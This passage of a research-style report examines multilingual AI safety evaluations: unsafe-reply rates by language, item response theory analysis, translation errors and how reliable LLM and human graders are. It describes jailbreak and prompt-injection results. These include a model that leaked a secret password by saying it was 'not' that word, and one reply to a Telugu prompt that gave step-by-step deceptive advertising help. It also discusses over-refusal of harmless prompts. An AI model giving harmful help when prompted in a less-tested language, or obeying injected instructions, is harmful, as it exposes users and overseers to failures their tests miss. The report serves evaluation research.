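Resource level is a poor explanation for this pattern, which Ma and colleagues describe as a resource divide, with weaker results in "lower-resource or culturally distinct contexts such as Japanese and Hindi". Japanese is a high-resource language, and Arabic, a medium-resource one, was GPT-5.2's joint best language for judging prompts. The items also came from different countries' rules, so the Japanese set may have been harder than the Arabic one. The scores show that models apply some national rules less reliably than general ideas of harm, but they don't isolate the effect of language.

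Each summary percentage is the average of a model's four mean scores, two for prompts and two for replies. The figure for Grok 4.1 Fast appears to be a mistake. The summary lists it as 45.97%, which is also the model's score for regulatory compliance, but its detailed results average 61.75%. Correcting the figure would move Grok from last place to above Doubao, which scored 51.75%.

Another result in the same study concerns models' own replies. Under one jailbreak attack, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe replies 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. That gap is larger than for any single language in the 2023 tests of GPT-4, even though Chinese is one of the best-resourced languages. The result covers one model under one attack, so it does not establish how frontier models in general behave, or even how Grok handles plain requests in Chinese. It does show that a model that scores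 well at recognising harmful Chinese text (0.82 for prompts on PolyGuardPrompt) can still fail badly when attacked in Chinese.

### A small open model in six languages

The newest evidence for low-resource languages comes from a much smaller model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. People still run models of this kind on their own computers, but it is far less capable than the frontier models of 2026.

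Gaikwad drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, in proportion to the sizes of its three groups: 50 self-contained requests, 25 that refer to an accompanying passage and 25 that ask for copyrighted text. Meta's NLLB model translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small classifier, Llama Guard 3, then labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The test took about two hours on a laptop.

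The copyright requests measured ability more than safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so its failure to comply in Yoruba did not indicate caution. Gaikwad excluded these requests from the results, leaving 75 requests in each language.

| Language | Unsafe replies: self-contained (of 50) | Unsafe replies: with a passage (of 25) | Unsafe replies: total (of 75) | Unsafe rate |
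|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10.7% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 | 9.3% |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6.7% |
| Five languages other than English | 11 | 24 | 35 (of 375) | 9.3% |

The true rate of unsafe replies in English could be nearly 4%, even though none of the 75 English replies was unsafe. If each reply has probability p of being unsafe, the chance of seeing none in 75 is (1 − p)^75, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3.9%. For the other five languages together, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 13%. The gap could therefore be as small as about three percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero. If the rates were equal, the probability that all 35 unsafe replies would fall outside English would be 0.13%.

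Most of the evidence for a gap comes from the requests with a passage. Their unsafe rate in the five languages was 19.2%, compared with 4.4% for the self-contained requests. The same probability calculation gives about 0.8% for the requests with a passage and about 13% for the self-contained ones, so the gap for self-contained requests could easily be chance. The rates for individual languages are too uncertain to rank. Swahili's true rate, for example, could be from about 5% to 20%.

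Translation and grading add further uncertainty. To check the translations, Gaikwad kept only prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed, and no language's rate changed by more than 2.4 points. Gaikwad did not run a similar check on the classifier. The high rate for Yoruba requests with a passage is based on six replies that no Yoruba speaker has read.

Gaikwad nonetheless calls the rates a lower bound because safety classifiers do much worse on prompts fully adapted to African languages. But a classifier that does poorly in a language may label harmless replies as unsafe as well as miss harmful ones, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

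The paper also contrasts the 9.3% with the 79% that Yong and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023, and treats the difference as consistent with two more years of safety training. But the 79% counts a request if it drew an unsafe answer in any of the languages tested. By a similar measure, the Llama result would be between 13% and 47%, depending on whether the same requests drew unsafe answers in several languages. In the two languages both studies tested, the single-language rates were not far apart. GPT-4 had an unsafe rate of 13.3% in Bengali and below 8% in Hindi, compared with 10.7% and 9.3% for Llama. The models and prompts differ, so these figures are weak evidence about a trend in either direction.

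### Languages outside the frontier tests

Of the seven languages in Anthropic's tests, English, French, Chinese and Russian are high-resource by share of Common Crawl, and Arabic, Korean and Hindi are medium-resource. Neither these tests nor the 18-language study by Ma and colleagues includes a low-resource language. The Llama test includes four, but it used a small, old model. Comparing the Claude and Llama results therefore changes both the model and the resource level.

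Hindi is the only language besides English in both sets of refusal tests. Each of the three Claude models in the April card had a lower unsafe rate in Hindi than in English, while Llama had seven unsafe replies in Hindi and none in English. This suggests that a medium-resource language need not be a weak point if a developer trains and tests for it, but it doesn't show how a Claude model would respond in Yoruba.

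The industry acknowledges the problem. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on testing in several languages, mainly for risks from weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. According to the brief, developers rarely do safety training outside English, and where they do, it covers only "a handful of high-resource languages". Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

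The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends reporting results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of as a single aggregate score. Anthropic's April card, published before the brief, already reported results by language, but its September card did not break down its harmful-request results this way.

Since no developer can test every language in depth, the brief proposes dividing languages into tiers. Developers would run full tests in languages chosen for their number of speakers, variety of scripts and likely misuse, run basic tests in a second group, and meet a minimum safety standard in low-resource languages. Tests of deliberate attacks would need to cover more languages, since attackers can pick one that hardly anyone uses with the model.

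The Frontier Model Forum also says it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models or from the filters around them, so its brief recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Anthropic's language table from April doesn't show which is responsible, because it gives one rate per language and does not compare the model with and without its filters.

Developers may also take longer to learn of safety problems in small languages. Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents, which developers can use to find and fix failures, draw mostly on English-language news. A harmful reply in Yoruba is less likely to be recorded there than the same reply in English. If so, faster fixes would mainly help speakers of languages that already get attention.

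How far an English score overstates refusal in other languages now depends on the model as well as the language. For plain requests to the Claude models in the April card, the English score overstated refusal in the other six languages by at most about 0.1 percentage points, and often understated it. Llama-3.1-8B had a perfect English score but gave harmful replies to roughly one prompt in eleven in the other languages. None of these results include a comparable figure for frontier models in Swahili, Bengali or Yoruba, and an English refusal rate near 100% does not show that those models refuse as often in these languages.

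## Does the gap lie in the models or in the test prompts?

A higher unsafe rate in Bengali than in English has several possible causes. The model may be worse at refusing in Bengali. The translator may have changed the request, or the request may concern something like an American identity number, which means little to most Bengali speakers. A comparison of unsafe rates combines all of these in one figure. In May 2026, researchers at Stanford University published an attempt to separate them, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*

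They tested 61 model configurations, each a model with particular settings for the randomness of its output, on the 315 prompts in MultiJail, the 2023 benchmark by Deng and colleagues. Each configuration received every prompt ten times in each of the benchmark's ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million replies. The configurations came from 16 models: six Gemini, four Grok, three GPT, two Claude and one DeepSeek. Most were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results do not describe the frontier models of 2026.

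### Item response theory

The team borrowed its method, item response theory, from educational testing. Suppose two pupils each answer seven out of ten questions correctly, but on different exam papers. Their scores are equal, yet one paper may have been much harder. Item response theory uses all the right and wrong answers to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. In the model, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty.

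In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain how this applies to language models. The models are the test-takers, the prompts are the questions, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. Each prompt also has a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. On a prompt with low discrimination, safer and less safe models get similar results.

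The Stanford researchers added terms for language:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here P(safe) is the probability of a safe reply, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. When x is zero, the probability is 50%.

| Term | Meaning | Varies by |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | The model's general tendency to reply safely | Model |
| δ (delta) | An adjustment for how well this model copes with this language | Model and language |
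| β (beta) | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Prompt |
| γ (gamma) | How much harder or easier the language makes prompts in general | Language |
| τ (tau) | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
| α (alpha) | The prompt's discrimination | Prompt |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero for English. A positive τ means models are less safe on a prompt in a given language than the other terms predict.

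The effect of a given τ in percentage points depends on how hard the prompt is for the model. If α is 1 and the other terms are zero, a model with θ = 0.92 replies safely to a fairly easy prompt with β = −2 with probability σ(2.92), or about 95%. If the prompt has a τ of 1 in Bengali, that probability falls to σ(1.92), or about 87%, and the unsafe rate rises from 5% to 13%. For a harder prompt with β = 0.92, the same τ would lower the probability of a safe reply from 50% to 27%.

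Separating γ from τ requires assumptions, because if every prompt were harder in Bengali by the same amount, one large γ would fit the data exactly as well as 315 equal values of τ. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchor prompts and assumed that they had almost no gap of their own in any language. They also built in an expectation that most values of τ are near zero and a few are large.

### How much the language matters

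To test the formula, the researchers held back a random fifth of the data and used the formula to predict which of those replies were safe. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen safe reply a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
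| Average rate for the language | 0.53 |
| Average rate for the model | 0.70 |
| Average rate for the model in that language | 0.71 |
| Average rate for the prompt in that language | 0.89 |
| The formula without τ | 0.89 |
| The full formula | 0.94 |

Predicting failures from the language alone was barely better than guessing. Adding the language to a prediction that already included the model barely improved it, even when each model could have its own weak languages. Knowing the particular prompt helped far more. Including τ, the term for each combination of prompt and language, raised the score from 0.89 to 0.94, so some failures were specific to particular combinations.

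Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in these values of τ. The consistency of the replies, however, did vary with resource level. Models were more likely to give both safe and harmful replies to the same prompt in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, so a test that collects one reply per prompt is less reliable in those languages.

### Models that were less safe in English

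For 22 of the 61 configurations, English was the least safe of the ten languages. Most of these were among the 20 Grok and DeepSeek configurations, while the GPT and Claude models were less safe in low-resource languages, as expected.

Different settings of one model behave very similarly, so the 22 configurations are not independent cases. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. The proportion hardly changed, but it is based on a handful of models from a few companies.

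English also had the highest unsafe rate when the researchers pooled all 61 configurations. Grok has a large influence on that average because it accounts for 16 of the configurations and has some of the highest unsafe rates. The table shows Grok's results in English and the three low-resource languages, with 50,400 attempts in each language.

| Language | Grok's unsafe rate | Replies showing incomprehension | Unsafe rate without those replies |
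|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 288 | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 2,040 | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 907 | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 330 | 12.5% |

Most of the difference came from the configurations that answer without first reasoning through the request. Their unsafe rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

Grok might have seemed safer in the other languages only because it failed to understand the prompts. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from models that take images as well as text. The models had lower unsafe rates in several low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but they did not refuse more often.

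The Stanford researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to look for replies in which Grok showed that it had not understood the language. Removing these replies, along with requests that the service had blocked, raised the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. Even if all 2,040 such replies in Javanese had been harmful, the unsafe rate would have been about 19%, still below the English rate. But the check counted any reply that engaged with the content as understanding, so it would have missed subtler failures, such as a vague, harmless answer to a half-understood request.

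### Do English prompts simply work best in English?

MultiJail's prompts may work best in their original language. If translation weakens a request, the request will draw fewer harmful replies, and a model will look safer in the other language than it is.

The Stanford researchers give three reasons to doubt this explanation. They expect the unfamiliar wording of a translation to make models less safe, not more. All the models received the same translations, so poor wording is unlikely to explain why Grok and GPT showed opposite patterns. Translation quality was also only weakly related to τ.

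The argument about unfamiliar wording does not fully answer the objection, because a fluent translation can still make a request sound milder. The contrast between model families is stronger evidence. A low overall unsafe rate does not explain why GPT followed the expected pattern and DeepSeek did not. A model that refuses nearly everything in English has little room to look safer in other languages, which might have hidden the effect of milder translations in the GPT models. But the researchers' standard DeepSeek configuration gave harmful replies to only about 2.8% of prompts across the ten languages, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4o mini.

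The best reply to the objection comes from XSafety, where the researchers again found that some models did worst in English. They describe the prompts as English-authored, but most were originally in Chinese, so an original-language advantage cannot explain the result. The 2023 models that Wang and colleagues tested on the same benchmark were all safest in English. The later reversal suggests that the models differ, although the two teams also used different judges.

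Open models differ in the same way. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared original English prompts with versions in up to 60 languages, using 200 prompts from HarmBench and 500 from WildGuardMix, another collection of harmful requests. The table shows unsafe rates for five of the models.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
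|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |

On the HarmBench prompts, Llama was much less safe in English, while Olmo was much safer. Both models received the same prompts, so the prompts alone cannot have caused the opposite results. Llama's small difference on WildGuardMix could easily be due to chance.

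Gemma was less safe in English on HarmBench but safer in English on WildGuardMix. The direction of its gap therefore seems to depend on the prompts, although the HarmBench difference could be due to chance, since the English rate there comes from only 13 harmful replies. The WildGuardMix difference is less likely to be due to chance.

The translated prompts in this study are not exact counterparts of the English ones. Neuwinger and colleagues removed the harmful terms from each request, translated the rest and filled the blanks with new terms in the target language. This avoids refusals by the translating model but changes some details of the request. The averages also include many low-resource languages, in which Llama may have failed to understand some prompts.

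*AIR-BENCH Live (Naphade, 2026)*, a benchmark based on government regulations, shows smaller differences. It tests models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and gives a reply 1 point for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance. The non-English averages below were calculated from the published English scores and four-language averages. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 in English and about 0.53 in the other languages, and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.45 and about 0.49. Both DeepSeek models scored higher outside English, as in the Stanford result, but Grok 4.3 showed no difference. Most models whose scores differed were safer in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the widest gap, scoring 0.65 in English and about 0.49 in the other languages.

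Even models from the same company can show different patterns. In Anthropic's own tests from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had its highest unsafe rate in English, whereas the two smaller Claude models in the Stanford study followed the expected pattern. The two studies used different prompts and different models, so they do not show whether the prompts or the models caused the difference. The Stanford researchers suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently, but they did not test this or any other cause of the reversal.

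### Errors and harmless requests in MultiJail

The gap may lie partly in the models and partly in the test prompts. To check the prompts, the Stanford researchers had one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate all 315 MultiJail translations in their language from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). Of the 945 translations, 40 scored 1 or 2 and another 66 had noticeable problems such as awkward grammar or lost nuance, for a combined 11%.

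The pass rate is 95.8% if only the 40 worst count as failures, and 88.8% if all 106 do. Both are below the 97% that Deng and colleagues aimed for in their own check, though the two teams may have applied different standards. The Stanford figures also depend on individual judgement, because each language had only one rater.

Bad translations were more common among the prompts with the largest gaps. Six of the 50 most extreme items had a score of 1 or 2, when chance would have produced about two. Four of the six were in Bengali and two were in Chinese, and they changed the request in ways that a reader of the English version would not suspect:

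- A request about hot-wiring a car, which means starting it without the key, became a Bengali question about warming up a car. The Chinese version was closer, but it sounded less clearly criminal.
- A question about drugging someone's drink turned into one about secretly drinking it in Chinese, and simply about drinking it in Bengali.
- In a question about selling drugs to children, the Bengali word for "drugs" meant medicine.
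- A question about attacking a country with nuclear weapons became a Bengali question about letting a country build them.

All six had a positive τ, so models looked less safe on them than expected. One likely reason is that a model willingly answers the milder question and the judge still counts the answer as harmful. The 40 worst translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for translations that scored 4 or 5. On average, bad translations made models look less safe outside English. They may have exaggerated the usual gap, but they don't explain well why some models did worst in English.

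The car request also distorts a finding about types of harm. The researchers report that the largest gaps are concentrated in physical crimes, such as theft and weapons offences, with theft at the top. The car request accounts for seven of the 15 most extreme combinations of prompt and language. Theft has 18 entries among the top 100, with an average τ of 4.02. Without those seven, the average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination, which the researchers cite as an abstract harm with smaller gaps. Theft therefore ranks first only because of this one request, though weapons offences still average 2.70.

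Translation errors do not fully explain the gap for that request. Its τ in Thai was 7.92, almost as high as in Bengali, although the Thai version was not among the six bad translations. The English term names a well-known method of car theft, and a translation that only describes the action may make the crime less obvious.

Some MultiJail prompts are barely harmful. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. GPT-5.2 rated the English wording of all 315 prompts and classed 45 (14%) as benign or mostly harmless. A model that refuses these prompts gets credit for safety even though it is over-refusing.

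These prompts can also lower the measured unsafe rate, because they count towards the total but give a model little opportunity to do harm. Without these 45 prompts, GPT-4's average rate in the 2023 tests would rise from 5.96% to about 7%, if none of its harmful replies came from them. The researchers found no significant link between a prompt's harmlessness and its τ, so harmless prompts do not seem to explain the differences between languages.

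A prompt can be translated perfectly and still fit the reader's culture poorly. Native speakers examined 30 items with extreme values of τ and the top score for translation quality, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Several requests contained American references, such as Social Security numbers and the FBI. In five of the 12, the request also seemed less threatening or less specific in the other culture, or had a different level of formality. The researchers consider these mismatches a plausible cause of some large gaps. However, they had no comparison group of prompts with small gaps, which might contain just as many American references.

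### Averages and single prompts

Across the whole benchmark, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Four automatic measures of translation quality had an average correlation with τ of about −0.10, and squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains. The native speakers' ratings correlated even more weakly with τ, at −0.01.

The 1% figure is compatible with the serious errors in the audit because only 4% of the rated translations were bad. Even a large effect on those items adds little to the variation across all of them. Translation errors should therefore have little effect on a comparison of average unsafe rates in Bengali and English. Individual prompts can still be badly mistranslated, so anyone studying why models fail on a particular Bengali prompt should first have a Bengali speaker read it.

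The 1% may also be too low. The automatic measures correlated only weakly with the native speakers' judgments, averaging 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. An inaccurate measure of quality tends to make a real relationship look weaker. None of the measures of translation quality would detect a request that is perfectly translated but culturally foreign.

Models can be safer on average in another language than in English and still be less safe on some prompts. English was the least safe language overall, but 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

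The estimates for single prompts also depend on the anchors. Standard methods for choosing them found no prompts that behaved consistently in all ten languages, so the researchers devised their own rule and tested it on simulated data that resembled their real results. The share of chosen anchors that were wrong was 2.5% when 10% of the simulated prompts had a true gap, and 27% when half of them did. If those gaps also all ran in the same direction, the rule did worse than choosing at random.

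Changing the reference language also indicates how stable the results are. When the researchers replaced English with each of the other languages in turn, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 items on average. The number of configurations that were least safe in English stayed between 19 and 22. The reversal also appears in the raw unsafe rates, which require no anchors, so it is better supported than any individual value of τ.

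Using a single θ for each model also simplifies the picture. The Stanford researchers found that models that refuse one type of harmful request in MultiJail tend to refuse the others, and concluded that one general trait explains most of the pattern. But across eight English safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one trait explained 47% of the variation between models, while three traits (strictness of refusal, truthfulness and handling of contextual harm) explained 77%.

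Both results can be right, because the eight benchmarks also cover truthfulness and over-refusal, while MultiJail was designed to contain only harmful requests. But AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests and still fell under different traits, so a model's θ on MultiJail may not predict how it does on another refusal benchmark. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless requests. A high θ may therefore partly reflect general caution, which MultiJail cannot distinguish from good judgement.

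The Stanford researchers describe all five model families as closed, although DeepSeek releases open-weight models. They focused on widely used services and left out other open models for lack of budget. They also did not examine any model's internal activations, so they do not trace the reversal to anything inside Grok or DeepSeek.

The labels are also less certain for the prompts with the largest gaps. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in addition to GPT-5.2, judge some of the replies. The three judges disagreed about whether a reply was safe in 17.7% of cases for the 100 most extreme items, compared with 9.8% for the rest. A large τ may therefore reflect a failure by the model, a bad translation, a foreign concept or a doubtful label. The researchers recommend using large values to find prompts that need repair, which is safer than treating each one as evidence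 of a weakness in the models.

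## Can refusals be graded reliably in other languages?

An unsafe rate can't be more accurate than the labels used to calculate it. To label a model's reply in Telugu, a researcher can ask a Telugu speaker to read it, give the Telugu text to an LLM judge, or give the judge an English machine translation. If the grader makes more mistakes in Telugu than in English, the researcher may find a safety gap between the two languages where none exists or miss a real one.

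### Three kinds of grader

Researchers usually treat native speakers' labels as the standard because native speakers understand idiom, politeness and local law, but they also disagree with each other. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test by government AI institutes in which four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their own labels on a second reading. Annotators also judge by the law they know. In the same test, the Cantonese annotator worked from a Canadian setting, where the copyright on T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" has expired, so a prompt about violating that copyright no longer described an offence.

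An LLM judge can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but it may understand a language no better than the model it is grading. Many researchers compare their judge with human labels, but they often skip low-resource languages, where judges are weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges for multilingual or low-resource work. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. Only four of the 33 concerned safety or toxicity, and three of those had no such comparison.

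Translating the reply lets the judge work in English, where researchers have tested judges most. But the translation may change the reply's meaning, and it can make nonsense readable. Vij and colleagues print a Telugu reply so garbled that they could only estimate its meaning, yet much of their English version reads like a short biography of a film star. A judge given only the English would have little evidence that a Telugu reader could not follow the original.

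An LLM judge can label the same answer differently after it is translated. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had GPT-4o mini answer questions in English, then translated the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate. Six LLM judges graded every version. In one case, a judge labeled a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labeled the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning.

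The judges agreed much more about refusal than about safety. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On 56 questions about violence, crime and similar harms, alpha for refusal was between 0.89 and 0.93 in all six languages. For safety, it was 0.60 in English, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu.

The high scores for refusal may not apply to replies that a model writes directly in Hindi or Farsi. Every refusal in this test was translated from English and probably kept its directness. The study also had no human labels, so it measured the judges' consistency rather than their accuracy.

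### The joint test by government institutes

Vij and colleagues describe a test that compared an LLM judge with native speakers in ten languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the test, and public bodies from Australia, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union took part. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) had published a first summary of the test in February 2025.

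The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), but did not say which results belong to which model. They started from 699 English prompts: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The jailbreaking prompts were mostly prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore its earlier instructions and, for example, reveal a password. The institutes used both human and machine translation to produce more than 6,000 new translations, which native speakers checked.

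A third model labeled each reply, and native speakers reviewed the labels. When they disagreed with the model, their label counted. Graders recorded separately whether a reply was a refusal and whether it was acceptable. An acceptable reply had to be relevant as well as safe, so the acceptability rate is not necessarily 100% minus the unsafe rate. Some of the prompts were harmless.

Averaged over the languages, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The first model's rate stayed above 80% in every language, and the second's stayed above 60%. The rates in all the languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English rates, and French was about one percentage point from English for both models.

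These overall rates average over larger differences between types of harm. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and acceptability fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. In the Japanese team's tests, prompt injections succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other model 33% and 23% of the time. Safeguards for intellectual property were the strongest in most languages. On privacy, scores were lower in English than in other languages, about 8 points below the best of them for one model and 14 points for the other.

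The overall rates are also hard to compare because the translators did not translate every prompt into every language. The Cantonese set had 148 prompts and the Farsi set had 248, and neither included jailbreaking prompts, the category in which models did worst.

When annotators judged a reply acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse, the two replies differed in content in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, the replies were similar but annotators judged them differently. For example, the English annotator thought one answer about disabling copyright protection was too vague to act on, while the French annotator considered a similar answer usable.

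### Where the judge and the native speakers disagreed

The judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Disagreement | A problem the annotators reported |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | The judge missed many refusals and many unacceptable replies |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Inconsistent replies, some of them unreadable |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | Borderline leaks, such as the first letter of a secret name |
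| Farsi | 8.9% | The judge missed refusals that came later in a reply |
| French | 8.3% | The judge sometimes accepted a warning as sufficient |
| Korean | 6.7% | Human reviewers also disagreed with one another |
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less | Warnings followed by harmful help, in English |

Resource level does not explain this order. Japanese, a high-resource language, had the most disagreement, while Kiswahili, a low-resource one, had little.

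The Japanese results show what the judge got wrong. The next table covers 400 replies from each model to the prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property, and leaves out the prompt injections.

| Label | Model 1: annotators | Model 1: judge | Model 2: annotators | Model 2: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 152 | 67 | 224 | 150 |
| Acceptable, not a refusal | 167 | 292 | 146 | 239 |
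| Unacceptable | 81 | 41 | 30 | 11 |

The judge flagged only 52 of the 111 replies that the annotators found unacceptable, and it flagged none that they accepted. Using its labels instead of the annotators' would lower the measured share of unacceptable replies from 13.9% to 6.5%.

A low disagreement rate can hide this weakness. The judge and the annotators agreed about acceptability on 95% of Model 2's replies and 90% of Model 1's, which makes the judge look better on Model 2. But most of Model 2's replies were acceptable, so two graders would often agree about them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, using the observed agreement (p_o) and the agreement expected by chance (p_e):

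κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For Model 2, the observed agreement (p_o) is 0.953 and the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.902, which gives a kappa of about 0.52. For Model 1, kappa is about 0.62. The judge was therefore less reliable on Model 2, despite the higher raw agreement, and missed 19 of that model's 30 unacceptable replies.

The annotators could see the name of the model and the judge's label before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree with the judge. If so, independent human labels would have differed from the judge's more often.

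### Replies that are hard to label

The judge and human annotators disagreed most often when a reply began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted the reply as factual and cautious, but the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. In a French prompt injection, the model declined to reveal a secret password but then disclosed it by telling the user that it was "not" that word, and the judge recorded the attack as a failure.

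Many replies were not in the language of the prompt. On the prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, the Japanese team found that 62% of the outputs it examined were in English. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and another answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. A judge's accuracy on such replies is weak evidence of how well it reads Telugu or Cantonese. One English reply to a Telugu prompt gave step-by-step help with a deceptive advertising campaign and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge accepted it, citing that section, although both models had refused the same request in English.

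Garbled or mistaken replies are also hard to grade, because a reply can be harmless without showing that the model behaved safely. The Telugu annotator noted that some replies were so hard to read that a grader could mark them safe, although they were not refusals. In a French test, a model was instructed to avoid discussing space travel, and the user then asked it to decode a question about the Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world, and its reply counted as acceptable only because of this error.

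Refusals can also be indirect. Vij and colleagues report that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, whose speakers may find them impolite. In Farsi, a model would often explain the problem before declining, or offer a legal alternative without saying that it would not help. The judge missed even explicit refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start.

Politeness could plausibly explain this style, but the institutes did not test that. Models may also refuse less clearly because they have had less safety training in these languages. The definition of a refusal may also account for part of the disagreement. The grading guide described it as an outright refusal with no compliance at any point, so it is unclear how to label a reply that changes the subject.

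### How grading errors create or hide a gap

Missing an indirect refusal matters little if the grader also checks whether the reply is harmful. In the Japanese results, the judge labelled all 159 missed refusals as acceptable, so they did not affect the acceptability rate. But many benchmarks count every reply not labelled a refusal as unsafe, so the same mistake can create a false safety gap between languages.

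The numbers in this table are invented. One model receives 100 harmful prompts in each of three languages and gives 20 harmful answers in each.

| Language | Refusals | Harmful answers | Garbled replies | Grading error | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 20 | 0 | None | 20% |
| Language A | 80, of which 30 are indirect | 20 | 0 | Indirect refusals count as unsafe | 50% |
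| Language B | 40 | 20 | 40 | Garbled replies count as safe behaviour | 20% |

In language A, the model refuses exactly as often as in English, but the judge creates a gap of 30 percentage points between the reported rates. In language B, the model refuses only half as many requests as in English, and a third of its 60 readable replies are harmful. Yet the reported rate matches the English one, so the model seems equally safe.

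Something like language B appears in real results. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that can call tools, including four small ones with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The small models' average harm rate fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages because they wrote worse answers, not because they refused more. An audit of the replies labelled non-harmful found that 70.1% were genuine refusals in English, but only 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages. Language failures made up much of the rest.

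Limiting the length of replies can also hide harm. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) allowed 768 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per reply. Non-English scripts need more tokens for the same content, so the limit cut off more replies outside English. A harmful answer that stops halfway is rated less specific and convincing, which lowers its harm score. The paper argues that refusal labels are largely unaffected because models usually refuse in their first sentences. The late refusals in Farsi suggest that this may not hold in every language.

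### When models refuse harmless requests

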